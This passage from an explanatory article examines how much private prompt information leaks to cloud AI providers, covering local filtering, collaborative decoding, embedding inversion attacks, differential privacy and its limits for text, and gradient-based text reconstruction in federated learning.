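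Some invented numbers show how little this may hide. If doctors diagnose the disease in 1 in 100,000 people a year and the hospital serves 200,000 people, it sees about two new cases a year. The chance that nobody else there received the same diagnosis in March is then roughly 85%. The provider doesn't have Anna's name, but it could learn it from an insurer's records, a local fundraising page or a colleague who knows why she is off work.

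The filter could also remove the month. That would leave an average of two other patients from the same year, but Anna is probably the only one who is pregnant. Hiding her pregnancy could lead to a dangerous answer, and hiding the disease would make the question impossible to answer. Placeholders work for Alice's rent because the subtraction is the same whatever the amounts are, whereas the right treatment depends on the disease. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in travel planning, where the cloud model can't use its information about a city if the filter has hidden the name.

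An observer guessing at random which of the 200,000 people the prompt was about would have a 1 in 200,000 chance of being right. After reading the filtered prompt and checking one other source, the observer could be almost certain. Deleting identifiers does not limit how much the observer's odds can improve. The improvement depends on how rare the combination of remaining details is and on what else the observer knows, and the filter usually cannot determine either. A formal guarantee would have to limit the improvement for every observer, including one with the insurer's records.

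A better filter would send the cloud model a more general question, such as which treatments for the disease are safe in pregnancy, and leave out the hospital and the month. The small local model would then apply the answer to Anna's case. This reveals much less, but the local model has to identify which details matter medically. If it left out a kidney problem, the cloud model might recommend a drug that would harm her.

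The provider can also see which account sent the question. If Anna asks from her own account, removing her name from the text may do little to hide her identity. A series of individually harmless questions can also reveal something private. Zerhoudi and colleagues give the example of a researcher whose reading list reveals a confidential project, although every paper on it is public.

### When filtering is worth using

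Filtering is most useful to someone who would otherwise send everything. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the 4-billion-parameter local model working alone solved 49.3% of the airline tasks, 37.7% of the shop tasks and 5.0% of the GAIA tasks. PAAC did better on all three, even under its strictest policy. Many people would find the local model inadequate and turn to an ordinary cloud service, which would receive every private item. For them, a filter that leaks 16% to 20% of those items is a large improvement.

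With a stronger local model, filtering would compare less favourably. Two of the three local models that Perplexity offers have 35 billion parameters, so someone with a powerful Mac may need the cloud for fewer tasks.

Filtering also has little effect on the quality of an answer that doesn't depend on the private detail. A cloud model can fix a program without seeing the password in it, or improve a letter without seeing the sender's bank account number. Removing these details keeps them out of the provider's logs, so an intruder who copies the logs won't get them. Removing names makes it harder to search the logs for a particular person, although someone determined to identify a patient could still use the remaining details.

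The main risk is that users trust the filter too much. A doctor who would never paste a patient's record into a cloud chatbot might do so after seeing a message that the software had removed all personal information. For that doctor, the filter would increase the private information that reaches the cloud.

### Sharing predictions instead of text

Another approach keeps the private text on the device and lets the two models write the reply together. *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this reveals. In one example, the cloud model receives only a question about which drug would improve a man's chances of survival, while the device's model also reads private notes describing a 70-year-old with severe heart failure.

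For each token of the reply, both models calculate a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The system then takes a weighted average:

p = αp_L + (1 − α)p_S

Here p_L comes from the large cloud model, p_S comes from the small local one, and α is the cloud model's weight. Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.3, so the local model had more influence. The token with the highest combined probability comes next in the reply.

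This combination was more accurate than either model alone. On 1,000 medical questions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model without the notes answered 38.7% correctly, and a 3-billion-parameter one with the notes answered 50.1%. Together they answered 66.4% correctly. On 1,000 questions about everyday situations, the combination answered 85.3% correctly, compared with 65.9% for the better model alone.

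The design has two versions. In one, the device uploads its probabilities and the cloud combines them with its own. If the notes mention heart failure, the local model may give "heart" and "failure" high probabilities even when it picks another word, so the upload can reveal parts of the notes that never appear in the reply. In the other version, the cloud sends its probabilities to the device, which combines them with its own and returns only the chosen token. Those tokens can still reveal information about the notes, because each one depends partly on them.

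To measure the leak, Zhang and colleagues marked the private phrases needed to answer each question. Their test, DecodeLeak, collects the 100 most likely tokens at every step and counts how many tokens from those phrases are in the lists. It uses the device's probabilities if the device uploads them, and otherwise the cloud model's own predictions given the reply so far. With the Llama models, the lists contained 68.5% of the private tokens in the first version and 58.8% in the second. With a pair of Qwen models, the figures were 56.6% and 43.0%.

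These percentages overstate how much private information the cloud model could extract, because a reply can run to 256 tokens, which produces thousands of candidates, and nothing marks the private ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the lists from the Qwen models to the cloud model and asked it to reconstruct the notes. It recovered 41.1% of the words in the notes when the device uploaded probabilities and 39.2% when the device sent only tokens. They didn't train a model for this or look for the best instructions, so a more determined attacker might recover more.

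Their defence, CoVEIL, changes what the device sends. If the device uploads probabilities, CoVEIL's formula lets it send at most one per step, for the token with the highest combined probability. With the Qwen models, CoVEIL reduced the share of private tokens in the lists from 56.6% to 13.7%, while accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 59.4%.

The 13.7% figure makes the protection look stronger than it is, because it counts only what the cloud gets from the uploaded probabilities. The cloud also sees the finished reply, so it could run the test designed for the other version, which found 43.0% of the private tokens from the reply alone.

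When the device sends only tokens, CoVEIL has to choose less revealing words, which directly affects the answer. Reducing the share from 43.0% to 40.4% lowered accuracy from 59.3% to 56.3%. Reducing it to 33.2% lowered accuracy to 41.4%, below the 44.5% that the better of the two Qwen models scored alone. At that setting, the user would get better answers from that Qwen model alone, and nothing from the notes would leave the device.

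At the strongest setting, accuracy fell to 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, yet the lists still contained 25.6% of the private tokens. Some of those tokens probably appeared because the public question made them likely, so not all of the original 43.0% leaked from the notes. Zhang and colleagues state that CoVEIL has no formal DP guarantee.

### Searching with text embeddings

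A search tool that sends only a text embedding doesn't have to edit the query. In tests by Zerhoudi and colleagues, sending only the embedding kept 99.9% of the search quality. Masking and rewriting the queries reduced search quality by 24% and still exposed 61% of the names and other sensitive items.

In 2023, Morris and colleagues introduced vec2text, an attack that turns embedding vectors back into text. In its best setting, it recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) adapted the attack to newer commercial encoders, the models that produce the embeddings.

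The attacker trains one network on millions of texts and their embeddings to draft a text from an embedding. The attacker then runs the draft through the same encoder and compares the result with the target embedding. A second network uses the difference to revise the draft. Elaasar and Lopes allowed up to five revisions. The attacker doesn't need the encoder's weights, only the ability to run it on chosen text, which any paying customer of a commercial encoder has.

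The test used 800 short texts of each kind, all 60 to 80 characters long. The table shows how many the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

| Text | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | Mistral's mistral-embed | GTR-base, an older open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General prompts | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| The general prompts, reworded | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
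| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Computer code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

Health prompts may have been easier to reconstruct because many follow a standard form, such as "What are the symptoms of...", which the networks can predict. But an exact match also requires the right disease, which the form doesn't supply. Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how often the other reconstructions named the right disease, and they caution that these prompts aren't clinical notes. More revisions or a wider search might recover more. Training the attack on OpenAI's encoder took about 62 hours on five graphics cards, after which an attacker could use it on any vector from that encoder.

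An attacker who can't run the encoder recovers much less of the wording. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (Huang, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who has only a leaked set of texts and their vectors. The attacker adds a small trainable layer to a public encoder, trains it to imitate the hidden one, and uses the imitation to build an inversion attack. With 8,000 leaked pairs, the reconstructed texts shared few word sequences with the originals. In one test, their similarity in meaning was 0.49 on a scale where 1 is identical, and it fell to 0.20 with 500 pairs.

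However, on a set of clinical notes, the same approach identified attributes such as age, sex and disease with 80% to 99% accuracy. A patient's diagnosis can therefore leak even when keeping the encoder secret hides their exact words.

A search provider usually knows which encoder produced a query vector, because the same encoder normally has to produce the document vectors for the two to be comparable. The attacker in Huang and colleagues' study is more like someone who has stolen a database of vectors without knowing where they came from.

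The provider may be able to work out what the user asked without inverting the vector. To answer a query, it finds the documents whose vectors are closest. If the closest ten are all about treating the same rare blood disease in pregnancy, it can guess the question.

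## Differential privacy: what it bounds and why it does not hide a prompt

None of the local filters limits how much a provider can learn from the text that gets through. Differential privacy (DP) does, and its limit holds for every observer, whatever else they know. DP works well for statistics about many people, but a prompt is much harder to protect because it comes from one person who wants an answer to that exact question.

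### The definition

DP is a property of a randomised procedure, or mechanism, that takes in a dataset and produces a result. A mechanism M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one person's data. Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the probability that the mechanism, run on D, gives a result in S. The constant e is about 2.718. Epsilon (ε) limits how far apart the probabilities for D and D′ can be, and delta (δ) allows a small extra difference. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped, so one person's data can't make any result much more or less likely.

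With δ at zero and epsilon at 0.1, one person's data can make a result at most 11% more likely. At epsilon 1, it can make the result up to 2.7 times as likely, and at epsilon 8, almost 3,000 times as likely.

Setting delta too high can undo the protection. Near and Darais describe a mechanism that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's full record. It satisfies the definition if delta is slightly above 1/n, so delta should be far smaller than 1/n. A common choice, 0.00001, is too large by this standard for a dataset of a million people, although it can still be reasonable for mechanisms whose design rules out such failures.

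Suppose a clinic wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain diagnosis, and the true count is 130. One patient can change the count by at most 1. The clinic draws a random number z from a Laplace distribution with density (ε/2)·e^(−ε|z|), which peaks sharply at zero and falls off equally on both sides. It adds z to the count and publishes the sum, say 131.4.

The clinic publishes a value y with density proportional to e^(−ε|y−130|). Without one of the 130 patients, the density would be proportional to e^(−ε|y−129|). The distances from y to 130 and to 129 differ by at most 1, so neither density is more than e^ε times the other, as DP requires.

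The noise is smaller than 3/ε about 95% of the time, so the published count is usually within 3 of the true count at ε = 1 and within 30 at ε = 0.1. Near and Darais point out that the noise is the same whether the count is 20 or 20 million, so counts of large groups lose almost no accuracy, while counts of small groups can lose nearly all of it.

### What epsilon means for an attacker

Suppose an attacker thinks a certain patient is equally likely to be among the 130 or not. By Bayes' rule, after seeing the published count, the attacker multiplies the odds that the patient is included by the ratio of the count's probability if the patient is included to its probability if not. When delta is zero, DP limits this ratio to e^ε. Even odds can therefore rise to at most e^ε to 1, a probability of e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

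| Epsilon | Odds multiply by at most | Attacker who starts at 50% | Attacker who starts at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 20 | 95.3% | 2.0% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 74.9% |

These percentages are upper limits, and attacks on complicated mechanisms often fall well short of them. But an attacker can reach the limit for the clinic's count. If the attacker knows every other patient's diagnosis, any published value of 130 or more multiplies the odds that the patient has the diagnosis by exactly e^ε. If the patient does have it, the published value is 130 or more half the time.

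According to Near and Darais, experts broadly agree that an epsilon of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many real systems use values between 1 and 20. In experiments, values near the top of that range have protected people in some cases but not in others. At epsilon 8, the mathematical guarantee rules out very little, so any protection comes from the difficulty of attacking that particular system.

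### Protecting a record, a message or a user

The definition depends on what counts as one person's data. Near and Darais consider this choice, the unit of privacy, more important in many ways than epsilon. In their example, a coffee stand sells 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, and one customer buys 610 of them. If the guarantee covers one purchase, an attacker can't tell whether the customer bought 610 or 611. But the attacker may easily tell 610 from 20, because the noise is only large enough to hide a single latte.

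Suppose a company publishes statistics about its chatbot with an epsilon of 1 per message, and one user has mentioned their illness in 50 messages. Removing that user changes the data by 50 messages, so the guarantee for the user weakens to an epsilon of 50.

To protect all of a user's messages together, the company can count at most k messages from each user and make the noise k times larger. A daily limit is weaker, since it protects what someone did on one day but not their daily habits. Likewise, a guarantee for single taxi trips can hide one journey while revealing where a regular passenger lives.

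### Repeated releases and later processing

When a mechanism uses the same data more than once, the epsilons add up. Ten releases at epsilon 0.1 have a total epsilon of at most 1. This rule, called composition, lets an organisation set a privacy budget in advance and stop when it runs out.

If the clinic published a fresh noisy count every week for a year at epsilon 1, the total epsilon would be 52. Anyone could average the 52 numbers, and the noise would mostly cancel out. If the true count had stayed the same, the average would almost always be within half a patient of it. More refined forms of DP give a smaller total epsilon for long series of releases, but repeated use still weakens the guarantee.

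Later processing, by contrast, doesn't weaken the guarantee. Once the clinic has published 131.4, anyone can round the number, plot it or give it to an AI model without increasing epsilon, as long as they don't go back to the raw data. The definition covers every possible set of results, so it also covers anything an attacker could compute from them. This protects against future attackers with better AI too, though they can still extract whatever a large epsilon allowed.

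### Checking a DP claim

NIST's announcement of its final guidelines gives the example of a software vendor that promises nobody will be able to re-identify people in a database. Gary Howarth, a co-author, said the final version made the draft's language more precise. He said there was "no simple answer" to how to balance privacy against usefulness.

The draft arranges the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid, where each layer depends on the ones beneath it. Epsilon and the unit of privacy are at the top, followed by the algorithm and its correctness, then security. The bottom layer covers who has access to the raw data and whether anyone needed to collect it.

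A seller who quotes only epsilon has therefore left out most of the guarantee. Two products might both have an epsilon of 2.5 and a delta of 0.00001, but if one protects all of a user's data and the other protects only a single event, the first guarantee is much stronger. A buyer also needs to know how many releases the epsilon covers and who sees the data before noise is added.

Software can break a guarantee that is correct in theory. Computers round numbers, so a small amount of noise can disappear when the software adds it to a very large number. The time a query takes can also reveal whether someone is in the data. Near and Darais therefore recommend well-tested libraries over custom code.

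### Adding noise on the server or on the device

The clinic's count is an example of central DP, because the clinic sees the raw data and adds noise to the result. In local DP, each device adds noise before sending anything. OpenDP's *The Local Model* notes that this protects the data even if someone intercepts it.

The oldest local method is randomised response, which dates from 1965. *BRR* (Carvalho, Vasiloudis and Feyisetan, 2021) uses a version for yes-or-no data in which the device sends the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. When ε is 1, the device sends the true answer 73% of the time.

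Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 people have a condition. About 4,076 devices would report "yes", including about 1,883 false reports from healthy people. The analyst knows the rate of false reports and can correct the total to about 3,000, but the estimate can easily be off by 190. A central server using Laplace noise at the same epsilon would usually be off by 3 or less. The local version is less accurate because all 10,000 devices add noise, while the server adds it only once.

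People collecting statistics can often accept this loss and recruit more participants. Apple's emoji counts, for example, are useful only for the most popular emojis. But a prompt is a single input, so its noise can't be averaged out across many people.

Central DP can't hide a prompt from the provider either, because the provider would have to read it before adding noise. Training a model with central DP protects people in the training data, but the provider can still read every prompt users send to the finished model.

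### Why strong local DP makes the server's answer useless

In local DP, the "dataset" is the user's own input, so any two prompts count as neighbours. Whatever the device sends must be almost as likely for a question about leukaemia as for one about pasta. At a small epsilon, the server can't determine which question it is answering.

A short derivation shows how much this costs. Take k prompts, x₁ to x_k, that each need a different answer. Let A_i be the set of replies that correctly answer x_i, so no reply belongs to two of these sets. Let R(x) be the server's reply to prompt x. The server computes it only from the device's noisy message, which makes it later processing, so R has the same epsilon as the message. With delta at zero, comparing each prompt with x₁ gives

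Pr[R(x_i) ∈ A_i] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(x₁) ∈ A_i]

Now add this up over all k prompts. The reply to x₁ can belong to at most one of the sets, so the probabilities on the right add up to at most 1, and

Σ Pr[R(x_i) ∈ A_i] ≤ e^ε

Dividing by k gives the server's average success rate, which is at most e^ε/k.

For 1,000 prompts that each ask about a different disease, a blind guess would be right 0.1% of the time. At epsilon 1, the server can be right at most 0.27% of the time. For the server to be right half the time, e^ε must be at least 500, so epsilon must be at least 6.2. At that level, an attacker who starts out unsure which of two diseases the user has could become 99.8% certain. With a million possible prompts, a 50% success rate requires an epsilon of at least 13.1.

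This limit applies however powerful the server is, because a correct reply can itself reveal the prompt. If a reply is right for only one of 1,000 possible prompts, anyone who sees the reply and knows it is right can work out which prompt was sent.

However, the limit applies to the server's reply, not to what the device does with it. A server could send every user the same guide to all 1,000 diseases, and the device, which has the prompt, could pick out the right page. The server would get no information about the prompt, and the user would still get the right answer. This works only if the guide is small enough to send and the device can find the right page.

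The limit also matters less when many prompts share an answer. If the only answers are "positive" and "negative", k is 2, and e^ε/k already exceeds 100% at epsilon 1. This helps explain why much of the early work on private text dealt with tasks such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

### Giving each word its own epsilon

Designers have made DP usable for prompts mainly by weakening its guarantee. In one approach, the device replaces every token with a randomly chosen one, and epsilon applies to each token separately.

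Even this doesn't work with a small epsilon. By the same derivation, with a vocabulary of 11,000 tokens and an epsilon of 1, the server could identify a token at most 0.025% of the time on average, so the text would be almost completely random. Systems that replace words therefore use a larger epsilon, restrict which replacements the device can choose, or do both.

The epsilons also add up over the prompt. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text with n tokens and an epsilon of 3 per token, for a total epsilon of 3n. For a 50-token prompt the total is 150, which gives a bound of e^150, a 66-digit number. A bound that large puts no meaningful limit on telling two completely different prompts apart.

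The smaller figure is a meaningful bound if two prompts differ in only one word. An observer who already knew the rest of the prompt could multiply their odds about that word by at most e³, or about 20. But private facts usually affect more than one word. Someone who asks about diabetes may also mention insulin, blood sugar and sore feet, and each altered word gives the observer more evidence.

Replacing words one for one also leaves the length of the text unchanged, as Meisenbacher and colleagues note, so the server learns that too.

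### Metric DP

Another way to weaken the guarantee is to protect similar words more than dissimilar ones. This is called metric DP, and it requires that

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) = y]

Here x and x′ are two possible words, y is the word the device sends, and d(x, x′) is the distance between x and x′, usually measured between their embeddings. Suppose "insulin" is at distance 1 from "metformin", another diabetes drug, and at distance 8 from "mortgage". At epsilon 1, seeing y can change the server's odds between the two drugs by a factor of at most 2.7. For "insulin" and "mortgage", the limit is almost 3,000. The server can therefore learn that the question is about medicine, even if it does not learn which drug the user takes.

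Madlib, an early method that Carvalho and colleagues describe, looks up a word's embedding, adds random noise to it and sends the word whose embedding is nearest to the result. The embeddings and the index for searching them can take up several gigabytes, too much for many phones in 2021. BRR shrinks each embedding to 256 bits, then applies randomised response to every bit. On film reviews, it did about as well as Madlib at low epsilons and better at higher ones.

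In BRR, the distance between two words is the number of bits in which they differ. At epsilon 1, the limit for two words that differ in 100 bits is e^100, so an epsilon of 1 in BRR doesn't mean the same as an epsilon of 1 for the clinic's count. Because the values aren't directly comparable, Carvalho and colleagues rescale epsilon by the typical distance between words before comparing BRR with Madlib.

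Metric DP is a poor fit for many sensitive prompts. It reveals the topic, which may itself be private, and blurs the exact drug or disease that the right answer depends on.

### InferDPT

Tong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *InferDPT*, used the fact that the device still knows the original prompt. Their system was for writing tasks, in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, continued a user's document. It works in three steps:

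1. The device replaces each token of the document at random and sends the altered version to GPT-4 with an unaltered writing instruction.
2. GPT-4 continues the altered document.
3. A small model on the device reads the original document and GPT-4's text, then writes a continuation that fits the original.

In the paper's example, the document is "Sam lives in downtown Boston". At an epsilon of 2 per token it becomes "Lin living at city Barcelona", and at 10 it becomes "Ben lives at urban Boston", which keeps the original city.

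The device chooses replacements with a method called RanText. It first adds random noise to a token's embedding and measures how far the embedding has moved. Every token within that distance of the original goes on a list of candidates. The device then picks one at random, with a probability proportional to

exp((ε/2) · (1 − distance to the original / largest distance allowed))

Closer tokens are more likely to be chosen, and a larger epsilon strengthens this bias. RanText covers only 11,000 common English tokens and deletes all others, including many names.

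Each prompt was the first 50 tokens of an existing article, and the task was to generate the next 100. The local model, Vicuna, had 7 billion parameters and took up 3.89 GB. InferDPT's epsilon was 3 per token. The table shows MAUVE scores, which measure how closely the generated text resembles human-written continuations, with higher scores being better.

| Text | Vicuna alone | InferDPT | GPT-4 with the original text |
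|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.197 | 0.587 | 0.671 |
| Wikipedia | 0.158 | 0.274 | 0.453 |
| Scientific papers | 0.366 | 0.395 | 0.736 |

Tong and colleagues describe the quality as comparable to GPT-4's. This is fair for news, where InferDPT closed about 82% of the gap between the two models. For scientific papers it closed only 8%, so sending the altered text to GPT-4 helped little. Continuing an article is also an easy test for this design, because many continuations are acceptable. A question about one drug's side effects has far fewer acceptable answers.

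RanText resisted the attacks in the paper well. At epsilon 6, an attacker who guessed the ten tokens closest to each altered one included the right token less than 10% of the time on average. With CusText+, an earlier method, an attacker recovered 40% of the tokens even at an epsilon of 0.01.

Tong and colleagues attribute the unchanged words to CusText+'s short lists of 20 candidates, one of which is the original word. But a nearly random choice from 20 words would leave only about 5% of words unchanged. Much of the rest are probably common words such as "the" and "of", which CusText+ doesn't replace, so even a tiny epsilon doesn't protect them.

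InferDPT proves that RanText satisfies local DP only for tokens on the same candidate list. But the device builds that list around the real token, so a different token would have had a different list. The proof doesn't account for this difference, although local DP requires comparing what the device would send for any two tokens.

The paper also argues that privacy risks don't accumulate, because the device alters each token only once. This is true of a single token, but the total epsilon for the whole 50-token document would be 150 even if every token had a full guarantee.

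### Reconstructing the altered text

Attacks on altered text have improved since these methods first appeared. *Differential Privacy for Text Analytics via Natural Text Sanitization* (2021) introduced SanText, an earlier word-replacement method. The paper tests it by hiding each altered word in turn and using BERT, a small language model, to guess the original from the surrounding text. On film reviews at epsilon 16, SanText raised BERT's error rate by 20% and lowered task accuracy by 4%.

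That attack ignores useful evidence. It doesn't use the replacement word itself, or the published probabilities with which the method chooses replacements. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, worked out the best possible attack for someone who has all of this information. The attacker chooses the original token x that maximises

Pr(y | x) · Pr(x) · Pr(c | x, y)

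Here y is the token the server received and c is the altered text around it. The first factor is how often the method turns x into y, the second is how common x is, and the third is how well x fits the context. For example, if the server receives "city", "town" may be a better guess than "hamlet" because "town" is far more common.

A real attacker has to estimate some of these probabilities. The researchers did so by altering similar text of their own and training a classifier on the results. At epsilon 4 on film reviews, their attack's success rate was 46.4% higher than the best earlier attack's. Tong was also the first author of InferDPT, whose tests had used weaker attacks of the older kind.

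Meisenbacher and colleagues argue that the 2024 tests weren't entirely fair, because longer texts had larger total epsilons than shorter ones. In their own experiments, they gave every document in a dataset the same total epsilon. They applied four word-replacement methods to restaurant and shop reviews, posts from a mental health forum, and company emails, then asked modern LLMs to reconstruct the originals.

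The LLMs could often work out the original meaning, and sometimes their reconstructions made it easier to identify the author. In other cases the reconstruction was harder to trace to its author than the altered text, and it always read more smoothly. One likely reason is that an LLM replaces the author's style with its own.

Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore suggest that users run this reconstruction themselves before sharing the text. Because the LLM works only from the altered version, this is post-processing and doesn't increase epsilon. For the same reason, an attacker who reconstructs the text hasn't broken the DP guarantee, which was too weak to prevent the reconstruction.

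Adding noise to text embeddings also trades usefulness for privacy. Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* that existing methods damage embeddings by adding equal noise to every number. Their system, SPARSE, lets the user choose what to hide, such as diseases or names. It compares sentences with and without those words to find which numbers in the embedding change most, then adds most of the noise to those numbers.

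SPARSE leaked less private information than two other DP methods under three inversion attacks, and it kept the embeddings more useful. Tsai and colleagues also prove that it satisfies metric DP and describe its guarantee as comparable, up to constant factors, to that of equal noise across the embedding. Those factors can be very large, because if SPARSE treats a number in the embedding as irrelevant to the chosen secret, its formula can reduce the noise on that number to a thousandth of the usual size. A user who chooses to hide diseases may therefore have almost no formal protection for their political views.

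*PrivTune* adds noise based on metric DP to the vectors that a device sends during split fine-tuning. On film reviews, it reduced the success rate of inversion attacks to about 10% and the model's performance by 3.33%. But *PrivTune* assumes that the server doesn't know how the device chooses the noise. A DP guarantee has to hold even if the attacker knows the whole method, as both papers by Tong and colleagues assume. The 10% figure is therefore evidence only about the attacks tested, and an attacker who studied the method might do better.

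### What differential privacy never covers

DP doesn't stop anyone from learning facts about a population and applying them to one person. In Near and Darais's example, DP statistics show that most people named Joe enjoy pumpkin spice lattes. Anyone who meets a Joe can then guess that he likes them, even if he never gave anyone his data. If statistics show that most people who take a certain drug have a certain disease, an insurer can guess the diagnosis of a customer who takes it. DP guarantees only that the customer's own record had little effect on the statistics.

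Information outside the protected unit has no guarantee either. Near and Darais point out that an email can describe someone other than its author, which makes it unclear whose privacy the unit should cover. A guarantee that covers everything one user wrote may not protect a friend whose illness several users discuss. InferDPT's instruction to GPT-4 is also outside the unit, so a user who wrote "continue this letter to my divorce lawyer" would reveal the subject regardless of how the device altered the letter. Exact figures that an organisation publishes alongside noisy ones are also unprotected.

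DP also leaves the raw data wherever it is stored. An organisation that publishes one set of DP statistics can then delete the originals or lock them away, but one that answers new questions on demand has to keep them available, where an intruder might reach them. Near and Darais warn organisations not to treat DP as a reason to collect more than they need. Local DP avoids putting a raw copy on the server, but the phone still stores the original messages, even if it adds noise to everything it sends.

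## Learning from data that stays on devices

A company that wants better word suggestions on its keyboard needs to know only which patterns many people share, not what any one person typed, so differential privacy (DP) suits this task much better than it suits a prompt. Federated learning, which Google introduced in 2017, lets private messages influence the model without collecting them on a server. *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) lists next-word prediction and emoji suggestion in Gboard among the uses of federated learning, along with "Hey Google" detection in Google's voice assistant.

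### One round of training

In the simplest version, each device runs the server's current model on its own text and measures how wrong the predictions were. It then calculates a gradient, which shows how much a slight increase in each weight would change the error. The server averages the gradients from all the devices, adjusts the model and starts the next round.

If θ stands for the model's weights and G₁ to G_c for the gradients from c devices, the adjustment is

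θ_new = θ − η · (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_c)/c

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In a common variant called FedAvg, each device takes several steps on its own and sends only the total change in its weights, which reduces traffic. If the devices are too small to train a whole model, designers can combine federated learning with a split model, as Jin and colleagues do, but then the hidden states can leak text as well.

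### Why a gradient can reveal the text

A single layer is enough to show the problem. Suppose the layer multiplies a list of input numbers x by a matrix of weights W to get its outputs. Let g be the list that gives how much the error L would change with each output. The gradient for the weights is then

∂L/∂W = xᵀg

Each entry is one input number times one entry of g. If a token's embedding is (2, 0, 1) and g is (3, −1), the device sends these six numbers:

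| | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 6 | −2 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 3 | 3 | −1 |

Both columns are multiples of (2, 0, 1). The server doesn't know g, but it can search the embedding table for the row proportional to either column. In federated learning, the server always has that table because it sent out the model.

When a device trains on two tokens, each column becomes a mixture of their embeddings. Both embeddings lie in the plane that the mixtures span, and the embedding of any other word almost never does. *DAGER* (2024) based an attack on this, testing which words' embeddings lie in the span. The test stops working once the text has as many tokens as each embedding has numbers, because the mixtures then span the whole space and every word passes. That limit is 768 tokens for the small Pythia-160M and 4,096 for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

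The embedding table's gradient can reveal the words even more directly. In models with separate input and output tables, the gradient is nonzero only in the input rows for tokens that the text used. Those rows therefore identify the words, but not their order.

### Recovering text from gradients

In 2019 researchers showed that a server could start from random data and adjust it until it produced the gradient that a device had sent. This worked well for images, because pixels can change gradually. Words can't, so early versions for text recovered only rough reconstructions of short passages, and only from small batches. (A batch is the set of texts behind one gradient.)

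DAGER was the first attack to recover whole batches of text exactly, in batches of up to 128 texts. It tests every vocabulary entry against the first layer's gradient to find which ones the batch contains, then builds sentences one token at a time, checking each extension against the second layer's gradient. The attack also works on LoRA training, so sending only a small adapter's gradients doesn't prevent it.

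Newer attacks handle large batches and noise better. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) generates many candidate sentences, calculates the gradient each would produce, and picks the few whose gradients best add up to the observed one. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces DAGER's pass-or-fail test with a gradual search that moves trial embeddings towards the space the gradient spans. The scores below, out of 100, measure how much of the text the attack recovered in the right order.

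| Attack | Model | Private text | Score | DAGER's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOMP | GPT-J | 16 long film reviews | 76.4 | 31.6 |
| SOMP | GPT-J | 16 short excerpts from film reviews | 92.6 | 87.1 |
| TIGER | Gemma 3 4B | 8 passages of 16 tokens | 92.2 | 85.7 |
| TIGER | Gemma 3 4B | The same, with noise of 0.00005 | 38.9 | 0 |

DAGER's low score on the long reviews is consistent with its known limit, since 16 reviews of up to 512 tokens each can total more than 4,096 tokens. SOMP still recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128. Li and Li also found that FedAvg's extra local steps didn't prevent the leak.

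Kalikman and colleagues overstate their result when they describe their noisy tests as the first successful reconstructions in settings defended by DP. They added noise to the gradients but report no epsilon for these tests, so the attack doesn't show that a real guarantee failed. They also tested noise levels only up to 0.001. In their own fine-tuning test, accuracy fell little until the noise exceeded 0.01, so a developer could probably have added ten times as much noise.

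### Secure aggregation

All these attacks are easiest when the server sees each device's gradient separately. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the gradients.

Suppose phones A, B and C hold the numbers 5, 2 and 4, and a server has to add them up. Each pair of phones agrees on a random number, which one phone adds and the other subtracts. Phones A and B agree on 31, A and C on 12, and B and C on 50. Phone A sends 5 + 31 + 12 = 48, B sends 2 − 31 + 50 = 21, and C sends 4 − 12 − 50 = −58. The random numbers cancel when the server adds these messages, leaving the correct total, 11. Real protocols draw the random numbers from a fixed range and wrap the results around within it, so a single message reveals nothing about the phone's number. They also need a way to finish the sum when a phone drops out.

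The protocol doesn't limit what the sum reveals. If the server secretly controlled phones B and C, it could subtract their numbers and learn A's. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues note in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) that such systems are vulnerable to fake participants, which is one reason some designers also add DP noise.

A participant who follows the rules may also be able to extract text from the average. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) points out that every participant receives the model before and after a round. A participant can compute the average gradient from the difference between the two, then subtract its own contribution to get the average for everyone else. Secure aggregation can't prevent this, because the attacker uses only the models that the server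 sends to all participants.

Their attacker lists the words in the average, assembles candidate sentences and calculates the gradient each sentence would produce. If a candidate was in the training text, its gradient should appear in the average with about the same strength for each of its words. The attacker subtracts the gradients of the sentences that pass this check, which makes the remaining ones easier to find, and repeats the process.

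In one test, the average covered four participants, each with 32 sentences from film reviews. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences word for word, and seven more passes recovered another 49. The sentences totaled up to 2,048 tokens, while DAGER's test stops working on that model at 768.
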